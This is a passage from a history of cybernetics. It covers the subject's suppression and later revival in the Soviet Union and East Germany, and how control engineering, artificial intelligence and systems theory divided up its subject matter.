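Soviet attacks on cybernetics began in May 1950, when the journalist Boris Agapov mocked American excitement about "thinking machines" in the literary newspaper *Literaturnaya gazeta*. He relied almost entirely on an issue of *Time* with a computer in military uniform on its cover, and he described Wiener as old, fleshy and fond of cigars. Research libraries then took Wiener's *Cybernetics* out of general circulation. More hostile articles followed from 1952, and in 1954 a standard dictionary of philosophy called cybernetics a "reactionary pseudoscience" that would turn workers into extensions of the machine.

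Some critics had arguments, which Segal (2021), in *The Introduction of Cybernetics in the GDR*, sorts into political, philosophical and practical ones. The theory was American, and its supporters' enthusiasm for automation recalled the time-and-motion management that Marxists associated with capitalist factories. Marxist philosophers also held that life, thought and society each have their own laws, so a single theory for animals and machines seemed crudely mechanistic to them. Some critics feared for particular sciences. Ivan Pavlov's theory of reflexes, then official doctrine in physiology, had no place for feedback, and a model of a self-regulating economy could be read as a defence of the market. The philosophical objection deserved an answer, because Wiener's physiological evidence was thin in 1948 and a Western physiologist could have made much the same complaint on non-Marxist grounds.

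The campaign was smaller than its reputation suggests, producing only about ten publications. Segal found no article on cybernetics in *Pravda*, the Party's main newspaper. Peters (2012), in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, found no direct evidence that Stalin took part, and argues that the critics objected to cybernetics mainly because it was American. Krushanov (2021), in *On the History of Cybernetics in the USSR*, also proposes revising the belief that Soviet philosophers persecuted the field. Geneticists had suffered far more from the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected Mendel's genetics with Stalin's backing.

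Technical work continued in the meantime. In Kiev, Ekaterina Shkabara and Lev Dashevskii were helping to build the first Soviet computer. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union*, the government expected scientists like them to "criticize and destroy" Western science and also to "overtake and surpass" it. In 1953 Shannon's theory of communication came out in Russian as "The Statistical Theory of Transmission of Electrical Signals". The translators avoided the words "information", "entropy" and "mathematical".

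### Changing the official view

Anatoly Kitov, a young army engineer, found Wiener's *Cybernetics* in 1952 in the secret library of a Moscow design bureau and decided it was serious science. He persuaded his former teacher, the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov, and drafted an article explaining the subject. The two then visited the mathematician Sergei Sobolev at his country house. Sobolev was deputy director of the Institute of Atomic Energy and had worked on the Soviet bomb, so his name gave the article considerable authority. Peters could not establish how much of the article Sobolev wrote.

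*Voprosy filosofii*, the philosophy journal that had printed some of the worst attacks, agreed to publish the article if the Party allowed it. Party officials told Kitov and Lyapunov that an immediate reversal was impossible and that they should give some public talks first. The two men lectured for about two years, and the article appeared in 1955. Flores (2022) describes it in *Soviet Cybernetics* as the first positive account of cybernetics in the Soviet scientific press.

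The same issue carried a defence of cybernetics by Ernest Kolman, a philosopher with a long record of denouncing mathematicians for ideological errors. He argued that capitalist countries would hardly be paying for cybernetics institutes, journals and international congresses merely to discredit Pavlov, when cheaper propaganda was available. Kolman was guessing at the value of a science from a rival's spending on it, as officials in Washington did a few years later when they began to worry about a cybernetics gap.

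Kitov, Lyapunov and Sobolev also changed cybernetics slightly as they imported it. They divided it into information theory, the theory of automatic control, and the theory of "automatic high-speed electronic calculating machines". Wiener had based his comparisons on self-correcting devices such as gun-aiming equipment and the thermostat, but the Soviet mathematicians based theirs on the computer, which they treated as a general machine for controlling anything. Peters notes that the Russian word for cybernetics is still nearly a synonym for the study of computing, which helps explain the later history of the Soviet institutes.

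Acceptance then came quickly. In 1958 Wiener's *Cybernetics* appeared in Russian, Lyapunov started the journal *Problems of Cybernetics*, and the engineer Igor Poletaev published *Signal*, the first original Soviet book on the subject. A year later the *Great Medical Encyclopedia* included a long article in which Yu. Shreyder defined cybernetics as the science of the general laws of control. When Wiener lectured in Moscow in 1960, some of his audience had to sit in the aisles and on the stairs.

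### Berg's council

In April 1959 Aksel Berg, an admiral and radio engineer who had been deputy minister of defence, sent the Academy of Sciences a report recommending a body to promote cybernetics. The academy created the Council on Cybernetics with Berg as chairman and Lyapunov as his deputy. Its first eight sections were mathematics, engineering, economics, mathematical machines, biology, linguistics, reliability theory and a "special" section for military work.

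The council attracted many scientists mainly because it offered protection. Lysenko still had Khrushchev's support, and a biologist who wrote openly about Mendel's genetics took a risk. As "biological cybernetics", the same work could treat genes as units of hereditary information, and its author answered to an admiral and a mathematician instead of Lysenko's allies. Linguists who studied the formal structure of language, a school that Stalinist critics had condemned, became specialists in "cybernetic linguistics". Physiologists who disagreed with Pavlov used the name in the same way. Gerovitch (2002), in *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak*, argues that Soviet cybernetics was a social movement for reforming science and society, whose members treated the language of computing as a language of objectivity. That explains why so many different people wanted to join. They were allied against a common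 opponent but had no shared subject to teach students.

The council grew fast.

| | 1962 | 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 170 | 500 |
| Institutions | 29 | 150 |
| Projects per institution | 5.9 | 3.3 |

The number of projects roughly tripled while the number of institutions rose fivefold, so the council grew mostly by adding institutions that each did a little cybernetics. By 1967 it had sections for chemistry, transport, energy and justice. One researcher complained to Lyapunov that Berg only demanded paperwork and wanted the council to grow.

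In 1960 and 1961 Lyapunov tried to establish an Institute of Cybernetics in Moscow, planned jointly with a group of linguists. Khrushchev refused to build more scientific institutes in the capital, and the council received the formal powers of an institute but no extra staff. Lyapunov lost faith in the project and refused to write for Berg's series *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*. The first volume came out in October 1961, just in time for a Party congress, as Gerovitch recounts in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*.

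In 1964 Wiener told an American interviewer that the Soviet Union had institutes in Moscow, Kiev, Leningrad, Yerevan, Tiflis, Samarkand, Tashkent and Novosibirsk, and perhaps others. He must have been counting generously, since Lyapunov's Moscow institute never opened. Even a shorter list would have far exceeded anything in the United States, where von Foerster ran a laboratory on three-year grants.

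### Kiev and the planned economy

The largest of these institutes grew out of the laboratory where Shkabara and Dashevskii had worked. Sergei Lebedev, who designed the first Soviet computer there, moved to Moscow, and the Ukrainian academy brought in Viktor Glushkov to run its computing. Glushkov was an algebraist whose 1951 thesis was on a class of infinite groups. In 1962 his computing centre became the Institute of Cybernetics. Its staff designed computers, including the small MIR machines for engineers, and worked on programming, automata and factory automation.

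State planning gave the government a reason to fund cybernetics. In a market economy, prices carry much of the information that firms need. Soviet planners had to collect it themselves from every factory and farm and turn it into instructions, and computers seemed the natural way to do this. At the 1961 Party congress, Khrushchev called for cybernetics and electronic computing in production, planning, accounting and management, and the congress described cybernetics as one of the major tools for creating a communist society.

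Kitov had already written to Khrushchev in January 1959 with a plan for managing the economy through a unified system of computers. According to TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was*, about a million people then worked in administration, and Kitov admitted that his system would need far fewer. The admission was probably unwise, since administrators would judge such plans. Glushkov later proposed a much larger scheme, a nationwide network of computing centres for planning and accounting. Gerovitch's *InterNyet* (2008) describes the many Party and government agencies that kept revising such proposals. Soviet scientists and officials tried repeatedly between 1959 and 1989 to build a national network, but none of the attempts succeeded, according to *How not to network a nation* (2016).

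Boris Malinovsky, a computer pioneer in Kiev, thought the resentment was about more than jobs. Cyberneticians claimed to have a science of managing society, based on mathematics and statistics instead of Marxism-Leninism. The Party could hardly let anyone else make that claim. But it still needed computers, and it kept funding the institutes that designed them. Planning therefore secured cybernetics a budget, but the money went to the part of the field that built machines.

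### Ashby in Russian

Ashby's textbook reached Soviet readers early in this expansion. Monoskop's *Ross Ashby*, an online bibliography, dates the Russian edition to 1959. Asaro's bibliography gives 1957, but 1959 is the better date because 1957 would put the book before the Russian edition of Wiener. Andrei Kolmogorov, the country's most eminent mathematician, wrote the preface, though he had his own definition of the field.

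The Russian translation of Ashby's book, *Vvedenie v kibernetiku*, ran to 432 pages, and a Moscow publisher issued a third, unchanged printing in 2006. A Russian educational website lists it under computer science, where a Russian reader would look for cybernetics, although the book's exercises need no computer.

The book's long life shows that people read it, but not that lecturers assigned its exercises. Soviet students had other introductions, such as Poletaev's *Signal* and Glushkov's own textbook. A student who wanted a job at the Kiev institute needed to know the material in Glushkov's. Ashby taught a general way of thinking about regulation, and the institute had no specific post for someone who was good at that.

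### Georg Klaus and the East German Party

East Germany first learned of cybernetics in 1952, when a journal translated one of the Soviet attacks on it a month after the attack appeared. The philosopher Georg Klaus did the most to reverse this verdict. He was a railway worker's son from Nuremberg. He had studied mathematics for three semesters when the Nazis arrested him for leading an illegal Communist Party group. In Dachau he played blindfold chess to keep his mind in order. After the war he became professor of logic at the Humboldt University in East Berlin. He read English and French but not Russian, and he made notes on Ashby's book.

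Klaus's first article on the subject for *Einheit*, the Party's theoretical journal, appeared in 1958 and was tactically skilful. He discussed Marx and the Soviet Union for seven pages before using the word "cybernetics". He then compared the speeds of three computers, giving the American ENIAC 250 multiplications per second, a Swedish machine 3,000 and the Soviet BESM 8,000. He added that Sputnik would have been impossible without calculating machines. His 1961 book went further and argued that cybernetics confirmed dialectical materialism, the official philosophy. He matched feedback with the Marxist idea that cause and effect act on each other, and suggested that game theory could simulate the class struggle.

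Segal reconstructs the disputes from archives, journals and interviews, because very little of the argument was published. Some opponents were dogmatic philosophers, but the physicist Robert Rompe and the biologist Rapoport also spoke against cybernetics in the academy. Natural scientists wanted to stay out of philosophical quarrels and feared for the boundaries between their disciplines. Klaus Fuchs-Kittowski accused Georg Klaus of being dogmatic himself, in a review that the main philosophy journal did not publish. Georg Klaus had survived a concentration camp and twice won a national prize, and Segal thinks his standing kept critics out of the journals.

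Political backing settled the matter for a while when Walter Ulbricht, the Party leader, told a congress in January 1963 that cybernetics deserved special promotion. He tied it to an economic reform that gave enterprises prices based on their costs and planned profits. Klaus's circle soon began advising managers. In 1965 he and Gerda Schnauß used Shannon's sampling theorem to work out how often the head of an association of state-owned firms needed reports. By the theorem, a quantity that never fluctuates faster than W cycles a week can be fully reconstructed from readings taken slightly more often than 2W times a week. If output has no cycle shorter than four weeks, W is 1/4 and the manager needs a report a little more often than every two weeks. More frequent reports would only add bureaucracy, and with fewer the manager would miss some changes in output.

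The mathematics is sound, but the manager has to know W beforehand and cannot work it out from sparse reports. A broken boiler also stops production at once, and a sudden stop has no highest frequency. Ashby's exercises about the general and the ship's bridge had the same weakness, but by 1965 the East Germans were using such arguments as practical advice for running factories, so the missing measurement mattered more.

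The institutions came after the political change. Klaus headed an academy commission from February 1961. When it became a full section in 1962, he asked the mathematician Kurt Schröder to lead it, because a well-known mathematician would more easily win it recognition. More than 600 people attended one of its conferences that year. The Central Institute for Cybernetics and Information Processes opened in 1968. A popular introduction by Klaus and his former student Heinz Liebscher went through nine editions.

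Teaching lagged far behind. Klaus-Dieter Wüstneck, who headed the higher education ministry's commission on cybernetics, told Segal that the ministry never carried out the commission's proposals, and that hundreds of young cyberneticians returned from training in the Soviet Union with no prospect of using what they had learned. At Illinois, by contrast, students found good jobs under other names. Wüstneck was describing his own commission's failure, and Segal warns that nearly all the people he interviewed, after the regime had rejected cybernetics and then collapsed, presented themselves as the regime's victims. But Wüstneck had little reason to invent the graduates, and his account is plausible because the state could found an institute by decree more easily than it could rewrite every university's curriculum.

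The Party also brought East German cybernetics to an end. Klaus had described the Party as a learning system, which implied that it could be wrong, and after the Prague Spring of 1968 its leaders would not tolerate that idea. In April 1969 the chief ideologist, Kurt Hager, attacked Liebscher in the Party newspaper, and the editor who had published Liebscher lost his job. Two years later the new leader, Erich Honecker, announced, in Segal's account, that "It is now finally proven that cybernetics and systems research are pseudosciences." No one had proved this. The Party's decisions to endorse cybernetics in 1963 and reject it in 1971 had little to do with results.

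Honecker's verdict damaged the philosophy of cybernetics more than its institutions. Klaus went on publishing, now in a series on the critique of bourgeois ideology. Economists were still holding conferences on cybernetics in 1985, and the Central Institute kept its name and continued its work on computing and control. After 1971, cyberneticians seem to have been safe as long as they used the word "cybernetics" to refer to machines.

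### One subject or an official heading?

Soviet cyberneticians never agreed on what they were studying. Peters collects several of their answers.

| Source | What cybernetics is about |
|---|---|
| Kolmogorov | The transmission, processing and storage of information |
| Andrei Markov Jr. | Networks of probable causes |
| Lyapunov | Set theory, and later the structure of algorithms |
| Sergei Yablonsky | Algebraic logic |
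| A Moscow conference of about 1,000 specialists, 1962 | The purposeful control of complex dynamic systems |

By 1964 Poletaev was complaining that cybernetics had become an "all-encompassing science of sciences" with no subject matter of its own. The geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky also mocked the field. After once putting a letter in the wrong envelope, he told Lyapunov that the result was "a complete cybernetics", meaning a mess.

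Peters concludes that by the 1970s little held the field together except its name and a shared interest in computer modelling. Gerovitch dates its decline into a "shallow fashionable trend" to the end of the 1960s. The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, which grew out of a Soviet work, gives nearly the opposite account, in which cybernetics finally took shape as a mathematical and physical science at the beginning of the 1970s. Both accounts can be right because they describe different groups of people. The alliance of reformers broke up as its members stopped needing it. Geneticists, for example, could work under their own name again after Lysenko lost power in the mid-1960s. The mathematicians and computer designers stayed, and the field that remained was more coherent.

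The best case for a real subject is the school of mathematical cybernetics that Yablonsky helped to found. Its central problem was to find the smallest circuit for a given task. Suppose a circuit has n inputs, each 0 or 1, and one output. The inputs have 2ⁿ combinations, and the output may be 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ different tasks. The number of different circuits with s switching elements grows roughly as sˢ. If every task is to have a circuit, sˢ must be at least as large as the number of tasks. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

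s log₂ s ≥ 2ⁿ,

and for large n this makes s at least about 2ⁿ/n. Shannon had used a counting argument of this kind in 1949. In 1958 Yablonsky's student Oleg Lupanov found a method of building a circuit for any task with hardly more elements than that.

Ashby's readers would have recognized this argument from capacity. But the Moscow mathematicians also had further problems to work on, since each could try to get closer to the limit or find it for another kind of circuit, and two of them would agree on whether a proof worked. Ashby's book lacked problems of this middling size. Yablonsky's students went on to train students of their own. Mathematical cybernetics in Moscow therefore fits the definition of a lasting discipline better than any cybernetics in Britain or America, though an American would have called it theoretical computer science and it hardly dealt with animals.

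In 1973 Glushkov's institute produced a two-volume *Encyclopedia of Cybernetics*, with over 1,700 articles by some 600 authors from 102 institutions. Most of the articles were on theoretical computer science, systems science, information theory, optimization and control. Glushkov thought that the West had combined the problems of computers and automatic control into a new science called computer science and had largely stopped using Wiener's word "cybernetics". The Soviet field had combined much the same problems but kept the word, though by the 1980s "informatics" was replacing it.

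### After 1991

The Central Institute in East Berlin closed at the end of 1991 with the rest of the East German academy's institutes, which the unification treaty had kept going only until then. Most of the Soviet institutes outlasted the Soviet Union, though some changed their names. The Institute of Engineering Cybernetics in Minsk, for example, became part of the United Institute of Informatics Problems.

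Several other institutions still have cybernetics in their names. The Kiev institute belongs to the National Academy of Sciences of Ukraine and is now named after Glushkov as well. Moscow State University has had a Faculty of Computational Mathematics and Cybernetics since 1970, and Kyiv's main university has a Faculty of Computer Science and Cybernetics. There are departments of cybernetics in Tallinn, and in Prague and Plzeň in the Czech Republic, and the Czech journal *Kybernetika* has appeared since 1965. The faculties and departments still have students and staff, but the students mostly learn programming, applied mathematics, control or artificial intelligence, and employers hire graduates for those skills.

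The general science has not quite disappeared either. Novikov's *Cybernetics* (2016), a short guide published in Moscow, proposes a new stage of the field called "cybernetics 2.0". A university of aerospace instrumentation in St Petersburg approved Ignatyev's *The Cybernetic Picture of the World* (2010), a teaching text on the older, broader subject. Two of its three reviewers came from philosophy institutions and one from an institute of informatics. But Krushanov writes in *Ontological Innovations of Cybernetics* that people now seldom recall cybernetics, and then mostly in connection with applied problems. He blames ordinary specialization for the loss of its wider promise.

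## Where the subject matter went: control engineering, artificial intelligence and systems theory

Most people who work on feedback, learning machines or complex systems have never called themselves cyberneticians. By the 1970s, control engineers, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and systems theorists had divided most of the subject matter of cybernetics among themselves. This section describes what each group took from cybernetics, what it left behind, and what it had that cyberneticians lacked.

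### Control engineering

Control engineers were using feedback before cybernetics existed. Harold Black invented the negative-feedback amplifier at Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1927. In 1932 his colleague Harry Nyquist published a way to predict from measurements whether a feedback loop will start to oscillate. Around 1940 Gordon Brown began teaching servomechanisms at MIT, with naval officers among his first students. These devices use feedback to make a motor or a gun follow a command. LeRoy MacColl of Bell Laboratories published a textbook on the subject in 1945, and another from MIT's wartime radar laboratory followed in 1947. Brown and Donald Campbell published *Principles of Servomechanisms* in 1948, the same year as Wiener's *Cybernetics*.

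The engineers adopted Wiener's statistical method for separating a signal from noise, but they did not take up his study of animals, and most did not use the name "cybernetics".

Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, tried to keep the name "cybernetics". He wrote *Engineering Cybernetics* (1954) while the American government, which had revoked his security clearance in 1950, barred him from leaving the country. He restricted the book to the parts of Wiener's science that engineers could use directly in designing controlled or guided systems, so most of its chapters deal with servomechanisms, delays, noise and relays. One late chapter covers ultrastability, the principle of Ashby's homeostat, and the last discusses von Neumann's question of how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts.

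Qian returned to China in 1955, and in 1962 he recruited Song Jian and Guan Zhaozhi to set up the country's first cybernetics laboratory. Song later used control theory to forecast China's population. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argues that his forecasts helped persuade the leadership to adopt the one-child policy. In this case engineers did take up the social side of cybernetics, treating the birth rate as something a government could set.

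### Keeping a tank warm

A small example shows what control engineers could offer a student. A heater has to keep a tank of water at a chosen temperature. Let x be the error, the number of degrees by which the water is too warm. Let d be the disturbance, measured as the error it would eventually cause if the heater did not respond, and let h be the heater's correction in the same units. If the tank takes about an hour to respond to a change, then with time in minutes

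60 dx/dt = −x + h + d.

The simplest controller makes the correction h proportional to the error x, so that h = −gx. The error settles at d/(1 + g). With g = 9, a cold inflow that would otherwise cool the tank by 10 degrees cools it by one, and most of that change happens in six minutes instead of an hour.

A larger g would seem to be better still, but suppose the heated water takes six minutes to reach the thermometer. The controller is then always acting on old news, and if g is too large the temperature swings more and more widely. At the borderline it swings by the same amount for ever. Putting a steady swing of frequency ω into the equation gives two conditions,

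1 + g cos 6ω = 0 and 60ω = g sin 6ω,

which hold together at g ≈ 16.4, with one swing every 23 minutes. An engineer therefore knows before building anything that 9 is safe and 20 is not.

An engineer without an equation can find the same limit on the real tank by raising g until the temperature starts to swing steadily. In 1942 John Ziegler and Nathaniel Nichols published rules for setting controllers from this test. For a controller this simple they recommended half the borderline value, which here is about 8. Two engineers in different factories would run the same test and get nearly the same answer, so the test is a good exemplar in Kuhn's sense.

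One of Ashby's tables can represent the same tank. Each entry is the error, in degrees, that results from one combination of disturbance and heater setting.

| Disturbance | Heater low | Heater normal | Heater high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold inflow | −20 | −10 | 0 |
| None | −10 | 0 | +10 |
| Hot inflow | 0 | +10 | +20 |

No error occurs twice in a column, so the law of requisite variety applies. Three settings are enough to hold the error at zero, but two settings leave at least two different errors. Yet an ordinary thermostat, which has only "on" and "off", keeps a room close to the right temperature in all kinds of weather by switching repeatedly. If it can switch once a minute, it has 2⁶⁰ possible sequences in an hour, so the law still holds if a "move" means an hour's worth of switching. But the table leaves out time, so a designer cannot use it to find out how often to switch, or that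 a six-minute delay makes a strong correction dangerous.

The table does have the advantage of accounting for the heater's limits. Suppose a cold inflow would cool the tank by 10 degrees and the heater can make up at most 8. The formula d/(1 + g) still predicts an error of one degree, which would take a correction of 9, but the tank ends up two degrees too cold. Listing what the heater can do first avoids this mistake. Engineers call the problem saturation and check for it separately. The table also works for cases like Ashby's butler, where there is no temperature to differentiate. But a student who wanted a job in a chemical works had an obvious reason to learn the engineers' method first.

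### State-space methods and the departments that kept the name

Around 1960 control engineers acquired a general theory of their own. Rudolf Kalman, a Hungarian-born mathematician and engineer working in the United States, described a system by its state, a list of numbers x that together with the inputs u determine what happens next:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu, y = Cx.

Here y stands for the instrument readings, and A, B and C are tables of coefficients. For the tank, the state might be the temperatures of the heating element and the water, while the thermometer measures only the water. Kalman found a simple test on A and C that shows, for any system of this form, whether the full state can be worked out from the readings. The temperature of the element can be worked out as long as heat passes from the element to the water, because it affects how fast the water warms. His filter, also published in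 1960, makes this kind of estimate from noisy readings by repeatedly correcting a model's prediction, and it helped to navigate the Apollo spacecraft.

Ashby's determinate machine also had a state, a rule for the next state, and inputs that choose the rule. Kalman's equations cover far fewer systems than Ashby's tables because they must be linear, but they give numerical results. Six years after Conant and Ashby's theorem on models, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved that a controller which removes a persistent disturbance completely, and continues to do so when the system's coefficients change slightly, must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. In the tank, such a controller adds up past errors and keeps adjusting the heater until the error is exactly zero. The running total is a model of a constant disturbance. The theorem is likewise narrower than Conant and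 Ashby's, but it defines "model" in a way that a controller can fail to meet.

A few universities still use "cybernetics" for this subject. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology in Trondheim has a Department of Engineering Cybernetics, which grew out of the control engineering group Jens Glad Balchen started in 1954. It teaches control, robotics and automation, and Norwegians commonly use *kybernetikk* for the whole field. The University of Stuttgart offers degrees in *Technische Kybernetik*. The Trondheim department trains its own engineers and PhDs, has employers for them in shipping and offshore oil, and has outlasted Reading's department, which offered a similar engineering degree. It meets the definition of a lasting discipline, but only the part of cybernetics that engineers elsewhere teach as control has lasted there.

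### A new name at Dartmouth

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a workshop proposal that John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, wrote in 1955 with Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM. According to Dartmouth's *The Research Conference Where AI Began*, the proposal started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can "in principle be so precisely described" that a machine can simulate it. The workshop took place in the summer of 1956, the year Ashby's textbook came out.

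McCarthy, in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), recalled asking the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000 for the Dartmouth meeting and receiving $7,500, which arrived too late for most people's summer plans. Participants came for short, partly separate visits, there was "no real joint work", and nobody wrote a report. Still, in *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, a commentary for the Santa Fe Institute's collection, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell credits the meeting with distinguishing AI from several related efforts and settling its main topics.

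McCarthy gave two reasons for the name "artificial intelligence". Shannon had wanted a modest title for *Automata Studies*, a volume of papers the two had collected, and McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian. In *The Dartmouth Workshop*, a 2006 memoir, he repeated that he chose the new name to "nail the flag to the mast" and make people work on intelligent behaviour. In a late 1980s review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection by historians and sociologists, he wrote that he had also wanted to escape association with cybernetics. He thought its concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and he wished to avoid having either to accept Wiener "as a guru" or to argue with him.

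McCarthy's remark about Wiener does not settle the matter, though people often quote it as if it did. He was recalling a motive from more than thirty years earlier, and he left it out of both his own accounts of the workshop. The two reasons are compatible, since *Automata Studies* was full of cybernetics, including Ashby's chapter "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier". If McCarthy meant to keep the cyberneticians out, he did not succeed, because the notes of Ray Solomonoff, who took part, list both Ashby and McCulloch among that summer's visitors.

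### Programs instead of machines

McCarthy thought the real novelty of the meeting was the idea that the key to AI was programming computers rather than building machines. He thought Wiener, von Neumann, McCulloch and Ashby had not seen the problem this way. Alan Turing had, in 1950, but when McCarthy later asked a panel of pioneers whether they had read Turing's paper early in their work, none had.

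Allen Newell and Herbert Simon stood out at Dartmouth with the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. Thomas Haigh's *Conjoined Twins* (2023), a column in *Communications of the ACM*, explains that the program treated a proof as a path through a tree of possible sequences of steps and used rules of thumb to cut off unpromising branches. Ashby's thinking was closer to this than the quarrel over names suggests. He too regarded solving a problem as selecting from a set of possibilities, but his homeostat tried its switch settings blindly. Newell and Simon's rules of thumb guided the selection, and because the program ran on a computer, anybody could change the rules and see whether it did better.

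Asaro's *Heinz von Foerster and the Bio-Computing Movements of the 1960s* describes a machine at von Foerster's laboratory, Murray Babcock's Adaptive Reorganizing Automaton, which was a set of electronic modules that imitated neurons. Connections conducted better the more signals used them, so the machine's history shaped its behaviour. Asaro admires the machine but concedes that it measured nothing and performed no needed task. It made sense only to people who already cared about self-organization. A checkers program, by contrast, could be tested by playing against its programmer.

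The AI researchers kept the cyberneticians' aim of explaining purpose and thought mechanically, but dropped the analog machines and most of the physiology. McCarthy wrote that he had not been considering human behaviour at all, "except as a clue to possible effective ways of doing tasks".

Cybernetics and artificial intelligence took longer to separate than is usually claimed. Umpleby dates the split to 1956 and says the two groups had little interaction afterwards. But Asaro lists Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon at the first conference on self-organizing systems in 1959, alongside McCulloch, Pask and von Foerster. He dates the firm division to the end of the 1960s and attributes it partly to struggles over funding.

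### Money and neural networks

The money for AI came mainly from the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). According to Haigh's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), ARPA reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world together, and most of this went to MIT and Stanford. It held no formal competitive reviews and asked for no specific results. McCarthy acknowledged that luck had helped. ARPA had new money just as the AI researchers were ready to ask for it, and J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who ran its computing office, thought the subject relevant. McCarthy wrote that AI would have grown much more slowly if they had needed the approval of the physicists, biologists and electrical engineers who sat on ordinary advisory committees. Von Foerster did need such people's approval. Asaro reports that at the end of 1963 he also lost, without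 warning, the Navy grant on which he had founded his laboratory.

ARPA's money was new, so AI did not simply take its funding from cybernetics. The fight over funds was fiercest within AI, over neural networks, the part of the field that came most directly from McCulloch. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, tells it as a fairy tale in which cybernetics has two daughters. One models the mind with simplified neurons, the other with computer programs, and they get on well until "Lord DARPA" (ARPA's later name) arrives with his money. Minsky and Papert are then the huntsmen sent to kill Snow White, the neural network daughter, with their book *Perceptrons* (1969).

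The best-known point in Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* can be proved in four lines of algebra. A single artificial neuron receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, multiplies them by weights a and b, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold t. No choice of a, b and t makes it output 1 exactly when the inputs differ.

- For inputs 0 and 0 it must say no, so 0 ≤ t.
- For 1 and 0 it must say yes, so a > t.
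- For 0 and 1 it must say yes, so b > t.
- For 1 and 1 it must say no, so a + b ≤ t.

Adding the two middle conditions gives a + b > 2t, and 2t is at least t because t is not negative, so the last condition cannot hold and no choice of weights works. A network with another layer of neurons can do the task, and by the 1980s one had learned it after 2,232 rounds of training. Papert complained that readers had taken a result about one-layer networks as proof that all networks were useless.

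Papert admitted to "some hostility" behind the research, and to annoyance that neural networks were using up funds and energy. The Open University's *Conclusion*, a page of course material, quotes this as a confession and ends the quotation with "Money was at stake". In Papert's essay that sentence comes a section later, in a remark about the field in general, and immediately after the admission he wrote that most of the motivation lay elsewhere. His account is also a defence. It is fair to say that money sharpened the dispute, but the algebra was correct regardless of who funded the work.

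Researchers continued to work on neural networks under names such as pattern recognition and machine learning. When Haigh wrote in 2023, "AI" referred almost entirely to neural networks. A large part of the cyberneticians' subject thus entered AI in the 1950s, fell out of favor there in the 1960s, and returned as the main line of work about forty years later.

### What AI had that cybernetics lacked

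Congress restricted ARPA's research spending in 1973, much as it had restricted the armed services' spending a few years earlier. Haigh tracks what followed through membership of the computing profession's special interest group on AI, which rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. Over the same years, mentions of "artificial intelligence" in English books kept rising, while mentions of "cybernetics" fell sharply. Membership costs little and shows interest more than employment, but its growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that the field depended on one sponsor.

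By then AI had a home in computer science departments. In 1965 Newell and Simon helped to set one up at what became Carnegie Mellon University, and Stanford, where McCarthy was building his laboratory, founded another. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science around 1970 and 15,121 in 1980–81. Most of these students wanted to program and few cared about the nature of thought, but their enrolment paid for posts in AI.

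Until the 1970s AI teachers relied mainly on an anthology, *Computers and Thought* (1963). The computing profession's model curriculum of 1968 had one AI course among 22, an elective labelled "essentially descriptive". In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), Haigh counts seven AI textbooks between 1971 and 1977. All eight authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford, and three had taken doctorates under Minsky. AI acquired laboratories, then money, then students and finally textbooks, whereas Ashby's book came out when cybernetics had hardly any of the other three.

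### Systems theory

Systems theory, the search for principles common to systems of every kind, looks on paper like the natural heir to Ashby's work. Its main founder was the Austrian biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy, who thought of organisms as open systems that exchange matter and energy with their surroundings. In 1954 he joined the economist Kenneth Boulding, the mathematician Anatol Rapoport and the physiologist Ralph Gerard in starting what became the Society for General Systems Research. It aimed, among other things, to reduce the duplication of theoretical work between fields. Wiener had given almost the same reason for coining "cybernetics".

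Bertalanffy distinguished systems theory from cybernetics. If a tank's heater is left at a fixed setting with no controller, the water still ends up at the same temperature whether it starts hot or cold, because the heat it loses comes to balance the heat it gains. Bertalanffy called this equifinality. He argued that living things do much of their regulating this way, without any device that measures an error, so he regarded cybernetics as one part of systems theory. Boulding took the same view in a 1956 article that arranged all systems in nine levels and put the thermostat on the third, above clockwork and below the living cell.

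In a 1958 article for the society's yearbook, Ashby contrasted Bertalanffy's method of examining existing systems for regularities with his own method of starting from all conceivable systems and narrowing them down. The two men used many of the same words, such as system, state, environment and equilibrium, but not always with the same meanings. Bertalanffy's "open" referred to matter and energy, whereas Ashby defined cybernetics as the study of systems open to energy but closed to information. These differences did not keep them apart socially, and Ashby served as the society's president from 1962 to 1964.

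Umpleby writes that while von Foerster's laboratory led American cybernetics, the leading American centre for systems research was the Mental Health Research Institute at the University of Michigan. James G. Miller directed it, and Boulding and Rapoport worked there. The institute survived, but over the following decades it became a centre for brain research. The society also survives, as the International Society for the Systems Sciences.

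Systems theory took the general part of cybernetics, the part engineers and programmers had least use for. It brought little that cybernetics lacked. It had a society, a yearbook and a good institute, but no set of exercises like Brown and Campbell's and no undergraduate degree that employers wanted.

### Umpleby's four traditions

Umpleby sorts the original cyberneticians into roughly four research traditions, each with its own societies.

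| Founders | What their cybernetics became | Main societies |
|---|---|---|
| Turing and von Neumann | Computer science, AI and robotics | Association for Computing Machinery, American Association for Artificial Intelligence |
| Wiener | Part of electrical engineering | Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society of the electrical engineers' institute |
| McCulloch | Second-order cybernetics | American Society for Cybernetics |
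| Bateson and Mead | Research in anthropology, psychology and family therapy | American Society for Cybernetics, the International Sociological Association's group on sociocybernetics |

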